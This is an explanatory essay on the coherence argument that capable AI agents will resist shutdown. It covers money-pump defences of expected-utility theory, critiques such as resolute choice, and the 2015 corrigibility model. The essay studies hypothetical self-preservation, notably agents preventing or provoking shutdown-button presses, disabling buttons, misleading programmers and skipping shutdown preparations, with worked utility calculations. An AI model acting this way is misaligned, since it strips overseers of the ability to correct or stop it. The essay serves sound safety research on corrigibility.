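# Money pumps, expected utility and the argument that capable AI will resist shutdown

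## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In AI safety, the coherence argument for shutdown resistance is that a capable artificial agent will have a motive to stop people from switching it off, unless its designers take special steps to prevent this. An agent whose preferences conflict with one another can end up paying for things it could have kept for free, and a capable agent presumably won't do that. According to the argument, the only agents safe from such losses are expected-utility maximisers, which choose as if they gave every outcome a numerical score and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted score. Under most ways of scoring outcomes, an agent does better by staying on. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro combined these ideas in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have since built on them.

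As a list of numbered steps, the argument looks like this:

1. An agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that some other available course beats by the agent's own preferences, whatever happens.
2. Capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So capable agents will be expected-utility maximisers.
4. Their utility will attach to states of the world.
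5. For most utility functions of that kind, being shut down scores worse than continuing to run.
6. So capable agents will have a motive to resist shutdown.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions, so the argument depends on premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. Premises 1 and 2 concern the structure of an agent's preferences, whatever those preferences are for, while premises 4 and 5 concern what the agent wants. Much of the dispute is about whether what an agent wants can be inferred from the structure of its preferences.

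As "motive" is used in step 6, an agent can have a motive to resist and still shut down, either because it would lose more than it gained by resisting or because it has no means to resist.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent prefers tea to coffee, roughly speaking, if it would pick tea when offered both. This definition doesn't depend on feelings, so it can apply to people, firms and software.

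A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a coin flip that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome at probability 1. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. The coin flip is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so an agent with those utilities would give up an apple to play.

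An expected-utility maximiser makes every choice as if by calculating this sum, but it need not do the calculation or store the numbers. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who thinks it taboo to put a price on a life. If he saves as many lives as his budget allows, he will still spend as though he had settled on a price. The scale of the utilities is also partly arbitrary, since doubling them all or adding a million to each leaves every choice the same.

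Dominated strategies can arise without any gambling. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. If she likes apples at all, she would have done better to make no trades, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. A money pump is a series of offers designed to lead an agent into this sort of loss. Each offer is acceptable to the agent, but by the end it has paid for something it could have kept for free.

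### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which an agent's preferences over lotteries are those of an expected-utility maximiser. The usual modern version has four conditions, known as the VNM axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Between tea and coffee, it likes tea more, likes coffee more, or counts them as exactly equal.
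- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water ranks tea above water.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and some other gamble between them loses to Y. Someone who prefers a holiday to a free lunch, and a free lunch to a broken leg, would swap the lunch for a holiday with a small enough risk of the broken leg, and would refuse if the risk were large enough.
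- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases. Someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers a coin flip for tea or nothing to a coin flip for coffee or nothing.

When all four axioms hold, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) > Σ qᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. An agent that breaks any of them has no such function. "Coherence" means having preferences that an expected-utility maximiser could have.

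An agent can choose between two options without preferring either or being indifferent between them, so the fact that it has to choose doesn't show that its preferences are complete. For example, a student torn between careers in law and music may stay torn when the law firm adds $100 to its salary offer. If the student had been indifferent, the extra $100 would have settled the choice. The student has a preferential gap between the two careers, and one such gap is enough to violate completeness.

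The theorem connects the axioms to a utility function and does not involve dominated strategies. Premise 1 therefore needs a further argument that an agent that violates an axiom can end up worse off by its own standards. Money pumps are the usual attempt to provide one.

### World-states and histories

Premise 4 is about what the utility function scores. A world-state is how the world is at a time, regardless of how it got that way. A history is a full sequence of states or observations, together with everything the agent did.

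Suppose a robot is tidying a living room, and at three o'clock its owner tells it to switch off. In one history the robot obeys, and the owner shelves the remaining books. In another it ignores the order, shelves the books and then switches off. At five o'clock the room is in the same state either way, with the books shelved and the robot off. A utility function over the state of the room at five has to give both histories the same number, but a utility function over histories can give 1 to the one in which the robot obeyed and 0 to the other.

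The VNM axioms allow either function. They don't restrict what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can be the state of a room or the whole history of how the room got that way. An agent can therefore be coherent and care a great deal about doing as it is told. A drawback of this freedom is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it in fact would, and 0 to the rest.

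In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a dog that would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Among the histories that contain the order, the dog prefers the one in which it complies. Thorstad argues that an agent that cared about respecting people's wishes would likewise distinguish between complying with a shutdown request and working around it.

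The distinction between states and histories is less sharp in practice, because a state can contain traces of the past. The robot might keep a log of the orders it received, and that log would be part of the room's state at five o'clock. But a robot that cares only about what is in the log at five can get what it wants by editing the log, which wouldn't work for a robot that cares about having obeyed.

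### How the argument took shape

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They included approximating a rational economic agent and self-protection. He summarised the reasoning in a ten-minute talk that March and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation, which he defined as losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example was someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles.

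Omohundro supported premise 2 by a comparison with markets and natural selection. In both, irrational behaviour leads to losses only when a competitor is exploiting it. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself can look for all its weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploits them, at least where the repair doesn't take too many resources. He then gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that allows people to turn it off scores very low by its own values, and he expected it to "act strongly to try and prevent that".

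Omohundro had assumed premise 4 earlier in the talk. He began by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world, without asking whether the goal might include how the system goes about it. He had a practical reason to favour goals about the world. A robot told to make the number in its win counter as large as possible can raise the counter without playing chess, and writing the goal in terms of what should happen in the world removes that shortcut. This is sound advice, but a designer could follow it and still write a goal about histories, such as winning games and stopping when asked.

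Seven years later, in *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), including Yudkowsky, took the first half of the argument as settled. They defined a rational agent as a von Neumann–Morgenstern one, and held that for almost any utility function such an agent has incentives to prevent its own shutdown, because it can score higher by continuing to operate. They wanted a corrigible agent, one that lacks those incentives and tolerates or assists correction by its developers, including shutdown. As a small test case they posed the shutdown problem, which is to design a competent agent that shuts down when told to and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the command. An agent might try to cause it if it values shutdown too highly, misbehaving to provoke its programmers into pressing the button.

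The formal model used by Soares and colleagues is less restrictive than premise 4. Utility in it depends on a short history: the agent's first action, what the agent then observes (including whether anyone has pressed the button), and its second action. The model therefore easily allows a utility function that rewards shutting down on command. Finding one without bad side effects was harder, and they reported that no proposal they examined met all their requirements. If they are right, giving up premise 4 makes a shutdown-friendly utility function possible, but writing one is still hard.

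Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues for the half of the argument that the 2015 paper had assumed. He argues that a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion, that an agent which avoids some self-defeating behaviour will look coherent in a corresponding respect. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he expects that humans won't be able to see where a powerful machine falls short, so it will look coherent to them. In a footnote he adds that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and that a mathematician would not call them proofs.

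Yudkowsky writes that coherence "says nothing about which things to value more than others". Leaving ties aside, there are six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, and any of them will keep a diner from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the original topping. Similarly, an agent that ranks possible histories of a living room can consistently put the obedient history at the top or at the bottom. Premises 1 to 3 could therefore all be true without supporting premise 4. Support for premise 4 has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from how developers train AI systems or from the jobs people want done.

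Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have not softened the conclusion since. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether a smart AI would let its developers change its goals if it could prevent them, and answer "No, not by default". *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces material from the same resources, extends this to shutdown. It argues that whatever goals the AI has, it will want to make shutdown less likely, because being shut down would make it much less likely to achieve them. Read literally, this is too strong, because an agent whose only goal is to stop when told achieves it by stopping. Thorstad makes a similar point with a less artificial case. Survival may serve one of an agent's goals and get in the way of another, such as respect for what people want,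 so nobody can infer that the agent will avoid shutdown without knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has.

### Why the argument matters

Nobody in this debate doubts that engineers can build a program that stops when someone presses a button, and Soares and colleagues call this straightforward for simple systems. They think the difficulty starts when an agent is autonomous and generally intelligent enough to consider disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button.

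If all six steps hold, this difficulty is worse than an ordinary defect, which better engineering tends to remove. On this account, a capable agent never accepts an outcome it ranks below another it could have got, and for most goals an avoidable shutdown is such an outcome. Accepting shutdown would therefore conflict with the agent's competence, and training that made it better at getting what it wants would also strengthen its reasons to resist shutdown.

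Patches look unpromising in that case. An obvious one is to add a penalty to the utility function for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to look for ways round the penalty's wording, and they compare the idea to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. They also raise the possibility of abandoning utility maximisation, though they had no replacement to propose.

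If premise 1 is false, there could be competent agents that avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, and some of them might have no reason to care how long they run. If premise 4 is false, a designer could keep expected utility and look for goals that cover how the agent gets its results as well as the results themselves. Building such agents or finding such goals might be very hard, but neither would require making the agent worse at pursuing its own goals.

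## How money pumps lead to expected utility

For each VNM axiom, defenders of premise 1 usually look for a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Completeness raises separate problems, so we assume for now that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Transitivity

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than itself. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza when the offers to trade begin.

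1. He can pay a penny to have pineapple instead of mushroom. He prefers pineapple, so he pays.
2. He can swap the pineapple for onion at no charge. He prefers onion, so he swaps.
3. He can swap the onion for mushroom at no charge. He prefers mushroom, so he swaps again.

He now has the mushroom slice he started with and one penny less. If his taste for pineapple is too weak to be worth a penny, a smaller price will do, as long as he would give up something to get what he prefers. He could also lose time swapping slices instead of money.

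The diner loses his penny because he treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that foresight defeats this kind of pump, though the diner's best course is to accept the first offer and refuse the second, rather than to refuse from the start. Suppose that refusing an offer ends the series, and that the diner works backwards from the last offer (backward induction). He knows he would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with mushroom. He likes pineapple better than mushroom, so he would refuse the second. The first offer is then a choice between pineapple for a penny and mushroom for nothing. He takes the pineapple, and there is nothing wrong with spending a penny on something he wanted.

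Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers to catch a diner with foresight. In this version, accepting an offer ends the series.

1. The diner can pay a penny to keep his mushroom slice and hear no more offers.
2. He can swap the mushroom for onion.
3. He can swap the mushroom for pineapple.

If he reached the third offer, he would take the pineapple. So at the second offer he would be choosing between onion and pineapple, and he would take the onion. That makes the first offer a choice between mushroom for a penny and onion for free. He prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so he pays. He could have kept the same slice for free by refusing all three offers, but he can't count on himself to do that.

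Another of Gustafsson's pumps repeats the offers that the agent turns down, and it also works on agents with foresight. But it works only if the agent still trusts itself to choose sensibly after making a move that no sensible agent would make. The rearranged pump doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the diner could reach the third offer without having made a mistake. He would then take the pineapple, which would make his earlier refusal of the onion a mistake, so he can't reach the third offer without one. The same reasoning then shows that he can't reach the second offer without a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer series in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for what it already had, provided that its preferences don't change when every option comes with a little extra money.

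Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he thinks a set of preferences is irrational if it would force the agent into a bad choice in even one possible situation. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet the offers in a money pump. A prediction about AI needs more than the possibility of such a situation, because circular preferences do no harm if the agent never meets one. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on Omohundro's claim that a self-improving AI would repair its weaknesses in advance.

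The pumps so far work only against agents whose preferences form a circle, but transitivity also rules out other preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a circle of strict preferences. We can produce such a circle by making the number of lumps depend on which of three cards she draws.

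| Gamble | Red card | Green card | Blue card |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second if she draws red, and she can't taste the difference if she draws green or blue. So she should prefer the first to the second. By the same reasoning she should prefer the second to the third (because of blue) and the third to the first (because of green). Now she has circular preferences, and the rearranged pump works on her too. The only new assumption is that she prefers one gamble to another if it is at least as good whichever card she draws and better for one of the cards.

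### Independence

Yudkowsky tests the independence axiom with a simplified version of a puzzle known as the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. It involves two choices:

- $1 million for sure, or a 90% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing;
- a 50% chance of $1 million, or a 45% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first with all the chances of winning halved, as if a coin flip decided whether people got to make the first choice.

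Set u($0) = 0 and u($5m) = 1. An expected-utility maximiser takes the sure million in the first choice if

u($1m) > 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

In the second choice it takes the chance of $1 million if

0.5 × u($1m) > 0.45 × 1, which again means u($1m) > 0.9.

An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose the million both times or the $5 million both times, but the popular combination of one of each would require u($1m) to be both above and below 0.9. In other words, both choices depend on whether the last $4 million would improve the agent's life at least one-ninth as much as the first million.

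To turn these preferences into a loss, Yudkowsky introduces a switch with two settings, A and B, which starts at A. Someone will flip a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing. On tails it gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if the switch is at B. Before the flip, A therefore amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, that penny is wasted. If it lands tails, the choice is between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers the sure million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back, and has spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

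Foresight protects against this pump too, because an agent that knows it will move the switch back has no reason to pay the first penny. Gustafsson has another pump that works even on an agent with foresight. The switch starts at B, and before the coin flip the agent can pay a penny to lock it there. If the agent declines and the coin lands tails, someone will offer to move the switch to A for free. The agent knows it would accept, so leaving the switch unlocked gives it a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, even minus a penny, so it pays for the lock. But it could have had the same chance for free by declining both offers, which would have left it a penny richer however the coin and the gamble turned out.

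This pump exploits agents whose preference between two prizes reverses when the chance of winning them shrinks. The independence axiom also rules out an agent that prefers X to Y but is indifferent between a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of Y. Gustafsson extends the pump to this agent by making X slightly worse. If the change is small enough, the agent still prefers the worsened X to Y, but it now prefers a 50% chance of Y to a 50% chance of the worsened X. Its preference therefore reverses, and the pump works on it too. This step assumes transitivity and that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse.

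### Continuity

Continuity rules out treating one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. No utility function fits these preferences, because if death has any finite utility, some risk of it is small enough to be worth taking for the second bar.

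Suppose she holds a lottery ticket that will almost certainly get her two candy bars, and will otherwise kill her. She will pay the same price to swap it for two candy bars for certain, whether the risk of death is one in a million or one in a trillion. A trader can therefore collect the full price while giving up almost nothing.

She got rid of the risk, and by her own preferences that was worth the price, even though the trades look like exploitation. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" and concedes that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could have kept, but he still finds it compelling. Premise 1, however, is about dominated strategies, and she hasn't pursued one. She may be a fanatic for putting even the slightest reduction in the risk of death ahead of all the candy in the world, but these trades don't show that she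 is failing by her own standards.

### From the axioms to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function for any agent that satisfies all four axioms. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The proof is easiest to follow for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, because it gives a method for finding the utilities.

Suppose the best outcome is $5 million and the worst is nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of $1 million, we offer the agent a choice between $1 million for sure and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. It will take the gamble if *p* is close enough to 1 and the sure $1 million if *p* is close enough to 0. Given the other axioms, continuity ensures that the agent is indifferent at some value of *p* in between. If that value is 0.93, the utility of $1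 million is 0.93.

By independence, the agent won't mind if this gamble, a 93% chance of $5 million, replaces the million inside a larger lottery. A 50% chance of $1 million is therefore as good to the agent as a 46.5% chance of $5 million (50% of 93%). That beats a 45% chance of $5 million, so the agent chooses the option with the million in both of Yudkowsky's choices. The same method works for any lottery. If each outcome xᵢ, which has probability pᵢ, is replaced with an equally good gamble that gives a chance u(xᵢ) of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst, the total chance of the best outcome is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The agent prefers the lottery for which this chance is larger, and by transitivity it ranks the original lotteries in the same order.

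A utility of 0.93 for $1 million describes which gambles the agent would accept. A cautious agent may have a number that high only because it hates to risk losing the money, so the number doesn't mean that $1 million would make the agent 93% as happy as $5 million would.

Dominated strategies play no part in this proof, so if a pump fails, the theorem can't make up for it.

Yudkowsky thinks the real case for expected utility rests on another result, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, though he admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem concerns strategies that aren't dominated. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to operate after seeing a test result, without knowing how common the disease is. Her decision rule specifies an action for each result, and it has one average loss if the patient is ill and another if the patient is well. The rule is undominated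 if no other rule does at least as well in both cases and better in one. Wald showed that, under some technical conditions, the doctor could have reached any undominated rule by starting with some probability that the patient is ill, updating it on the test result, and minimising her expected loss.

Wald's result goes beyond the VNM theorem, which takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, because it gives a reason to act as though one had probabilities even when nobody has provided any. But the doctor's losses are numbers from the start, and Wald's theorem compares rules by averaging those numbers over the possible test results. It therefore assumes much of what premise 1 is supposed to establish. An agent with Allais preferences, which doesn't evaluate gambles by averaging, could reject that starting point.

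### Sticking to a plan

An agent with Allais preferences can avoid paying for the lock by planning, before the flip, to decline both offers and then sticking to that plan. Gustafsson's pump works only because the agent abandons the plan after the coin lands tails and takes the sure million.

The economist Peter Hammond identified conditions that rule out the simple escape. His *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) models decisions as trees in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. It derives independence from assumptions that amount to two conditions. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan it made at the start. The second is that at each point the agent considers only what is still possible, as if the remaining part of the tree were the whole problem.

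The switch shows how the derivation works. Suppose an agent prefers the sure million to a 90% chance of $5 million. After tails, those are the only options left. By the second condition, the agent will choose as if it were being offered them for the first time, so it will take the million. By dynamic consistency, this must also have been its plan before the flip. But before the flip, planning to take the million meant choosing a 50% chance of $1 million over a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent must therefore go for the million in both choices, as independence requires. Hammond also assumed that the agent has a rule for every possible finite tree. He showed that these assumptions, together with a continuity condition, hold exactly when the agent's behaviour maximises expected utility.

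The philosopher Edward McClennen, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, gave up the second condition. His resolute chooser looks at the whole tree, picks the best plan and sticks to it. If it has Allais preferences, which violate independence, it still avoids wasting money, because it plans to keep the switch at B, doesn't pay for the lock, and turns down the sure million when the coin lands tails.

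Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that money pumps work only on agents that make their decisions separately, and that such agents can be exploited even when they know the full schedule of offers. On his view, a pump therefore supports only the claim that agents should follow the axioms if they decide this way. He adds that deciding everything together is often inconvenient, and that a person's self-control may not extend far enough into the future to make it possible.

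Gustafsson thinks resolute choice fails under either of two explanations of how it works. If the agent still prefers the million after tails but turns it down, it acts against its own preferences. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because those preferences are supposed to cover everything the agent cares about. If making the plan changed the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants the million, it escaped the pump by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. Gustafsson thinks this supports his argument. As Rabinowicz reads him, McClennen would rather say that the commitment overrides the preference, because the plan is a fair compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves and both gain from it.

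Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but premise 1 is about whether agents end up worse off, and the resolute chooser doesn't. Turning down a sure million after tails for a 90% chance of $5 million isn't dominated either, because it usually pays more. Limited self-control may also be less of an obstacle for software, since a developer could perhaps write it to follow whatever plan it settled on at the start. So it seems an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

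Such an agent isn't necessarily easier to switch off. It still prefers more money to less and a higher chance of a prize to a lower one. If shutdown would reduce its chances of getting what it wants, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not it satisfies independence.

### The 2026 debate over independence

In *On The Independence Axiom* (March 2026), Kendiukhov compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before some found consistent geometries without it. He accepts Hammond's derivation but points out that it shows independence is sufficient to prevent exploitation, not that it is necessary. He argues that an agent that always carries out its plans is safe from exploitation, and that resolute choosers do this without satisfying independence.

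Kendiukhov at first made the same claim about sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will do later and plan around it. One commenter replied that this was wrong under the usual definition of a money pump. The agent that pays for the lock is a sophisticated chooser, because it correctly predicts that it would take the million after tails and makes the best plan it can given that prediction. Yet the plan is dominated, because declining both offers would have given the agent the same chance of $5 million and saved it a penny. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note to the post.

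Other commenters objected to resolute choice itself. One argued that an agent that ignores what is still possible passes up an option it would rather have, and that this is what makes money pumps bad. But the resolute chooser turns down the million only after tails, as part of the plan it liked best before the flip. An agent that always follows its latest preference also loses money, by paying for the lock.

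The same commenter found a mistake in Kendiukhov's defence of Allais preferences. Kendiukhov had argued that people can sensibly take more risk when the rest of a gamble provides a safety net. In Allais's original version, the first choice is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice removes the 89% chance of $1 million from both options. The argument predicts that people will take more risk in the first choice, which has the safety net, but they play safe there and take the risk in the second.

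Kendiukhov's other main example comes from ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Its proponents judge a repeated gamble by how fast one gambler's wealth grows over time rather than by the average across many gamblers. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. On average, each flip multiplies the stake by 1.05. But a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Someone who starts with $1,000 and stakes everything for 100 flips will typically finish with about $5, though the average over all possible runs is above $130,000.

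An agent that cares about its growth rate won't stake everything on this coin. Kendiukhov thinks such an agent violates independence, because how it values a gamble depends on the whole process the gamble belongs to. A commenter doubted this, since an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth would also refuse the bet, and that agent satisfies independence. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents behave differently when winnings add up instead of multiplying, and the thread didn't settle the matter. The resolute chooser with Allais preferences is a clearer counterexample, at least if the outcomes are sums of money and don't include feelings such as disappointment.

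In a sequel, *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026), Kendiukhov argues that we can't judge whether a way of valuing gambles is coherent without knowing how the agent's plans constrain its later choices. He therefore no longer treats independence as an axiom to judge by itself. The VNM theorem doesn't specify how plans constrain choices, because it covers preferences over lotteries, not sequences of decisions.

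Premise 2 relies partly on the idea that competition eliminates agents with losing strategies. A commenter on the March post asked whether, in a market of smart AIs that make decisions in different ways, the ones that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources. Another replied that it depends on how one measures success. If the measure is expected resources, agents that maximise expected resources will do best. In the coin example, the gamblers who stake everything on every flip have the highest average wealth, even though nearly all of them end up poor.

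## How expected utility produces a motive to avoid shutdown

Suppose that capable agents maximise expected utility, as step 3 of the argument concludes. Whether such an agent has a motive to resist shutdown depends on how much utility it gets from shutting down compared with carrying on. Soares and colleagues proved in a 2015 paper that an agent can have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button if shutting down gives it too little utility or too much.

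### A model with three steps

In the model, the agent takes a first action, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a final action, such as shutting down. The first action can affect how likely the programmers are to press the button.

The programmers have two utility functions. The first, U_N, describes the agent's normal task. They want a shutdown button because U_N may contain mistakes. The second, U_S, gives a high score to shutting down and a low score to anything else. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Once somebody has pressed it, the agent shuts down, because nothing else scores as high. But when the agent takes its first action, it doesn't know which function will apply, and it may be able to influence whether anyone presses the button.

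The scale of U_S is arbitrary if the agent uses only that function, but the size of the shutdown score matters in the combined function because the agent can compare it with the score it would get from doing the task.

Let *v* be the value of the agent's default action if nobody presses the button, *s* the value of shutting down if somebody does, and *q* the probability that nobody does. Suppose the agent could instead interfere, which lowers the value of the task by *c* and changes the probability of no press from *q* to *r*. Its expected utilities are:

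- default: qv + (1 − q)s
- interfering: r(v − c) + (1 − r)s

Subtracting the first from the second, we find that the agent interferes when

(r − q)(v − s) > rc.

The left side is what the agent gains by making the outcome it prefers more likely. The right side is the expected loss, which the agent incurs only if nobody presses the button, because after a press only the shutdown score counts.

Both theorems follow from this inequality. If interfering makes a press less likely, *r* is greater than *q*, and the agent interferes when s < v − rc/(r − q). Any way of preventing a press is therefore worthwhile if the shutdown value is low enough, which is the first theorem. If interfering makes a press more likely, *r* is less than *q*, and the agent interferes when s > v + rc/(q − r). Any way of causing a press is therefore worthwhile if the shutdown value is high enough, which is the second theorem.

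### Too low, too high and just right

For example, suppose the default action has a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Interfering reduces utility by 1 and can change that chance to 0.1 or 0.9.

| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5s = 5 + 0.5s |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1s = 8.1 + 0.1s |
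| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9s = 0.9 + 0.9s |

Preventing a press beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1*s* > 5 + 0.5*s*, or *s* < 7.75. Causing a press beats the default when 0.9 + 0.9*s* > 5 + 0.5*s*, or *s* > 10.25. Between those values, the agent leaves the button alone. This range extends further below 10 than above it because an agent that prevents a press will probably incur the penalty for interfering, while an agent that causes one probably won't.

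The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by interfering. If interfering lowers its utility by 0.1, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and if it lowers it by 0.01, from 9.9775 to 10.0025. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, the only safe value is exactly 10. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to interfere that lose it less utility, so a roughly suitable number is less likely to be safe.

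A larger loss from interfering has the opposite effect. If preventing a press lowers the agent's utility by 5 instead of 1, the agent leaves the button alone even when shutdown is worth nothing to it, because its expected utility is 5 by default and only 4.5 if it prevents a press. By the first theorem, the agent would interfere if shutdown were worth little enough to it, but that value may be far below what shutdown is worth to it now.

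The same reasoning applies to choices that don't involve shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the 2015 paper, gives the example of a gambler whose coin flip pays either $100 or $10. The gambler would accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if this raised the chance of winning it to 75%, since the average payout would rise from $55 to $70. But if both sides of the coin paid $100, it would be foolish to give up anything to change the odds.

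### Utility indifference

In the example, the programmers could make the agent leave the button alone by setting the value of shutdown at 10. But this works only while carrying on is also worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of carrying on to 50, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown, and if a setback lowers that value to 3, it has a reason to get someone to press the button. The programmers also may not know the right number when they build the agent.

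Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown to match. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_S plus a correction if somebody presses the button. For each first action *a*, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have got from its task, and the second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down.

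In the example, the default action is now worth 10 and interfering is worth 9, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent takes the default action. It won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction depends only on its first action and so can't affect which final action is best.

The method makes the agent choose its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, and this leads to two problems.

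First, the agent won't prepare for shutdown. Suppose it is about to write software for some heavy machinery, and making the machinery stop on command would take extra work. Carrying on is worth 10 in utility if it skips the work and 9.9 if it does the work. Let U_S be −1,000 if somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps running, and 0 if everything stops. An agent that skips the work gets a correction of 1,010, which brings its utility after a press back up to 10. An agent that does the work gets 9.9. So it skips the work, and would do so however large the penalty, because the correction always cancels it. Likewise, an agent that builds other agents or rewrites its own code has no reason to make sure that the new version will shut down when told to.

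The second problem is that the agent can have a reason to make bad news trigger the button. In an example from the 2015 paper, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of the task given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that can't reach the button might instead plan to do something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

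Soares and colleagues thought the second problem might be fixed by having the agent reason about what its actions cause, instead of treating a press as evidence about the coin. The first problem seemed harder to them because the method depends on the compensation that makes the agent neglect its preparations.

A later method called causal indifference handles the machinery example. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as asking the agent to do well both in a world where it is told to shut down and in one where it isn't, while ignoring its own influence on which world it ends up in. Skipping the work scores 10 in one world and −1,000 in the other, while doing the work scores 9.9 and 0, so the agent does it. But causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, and people who don't know what the agent is doing may not realise that they should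 stop it.

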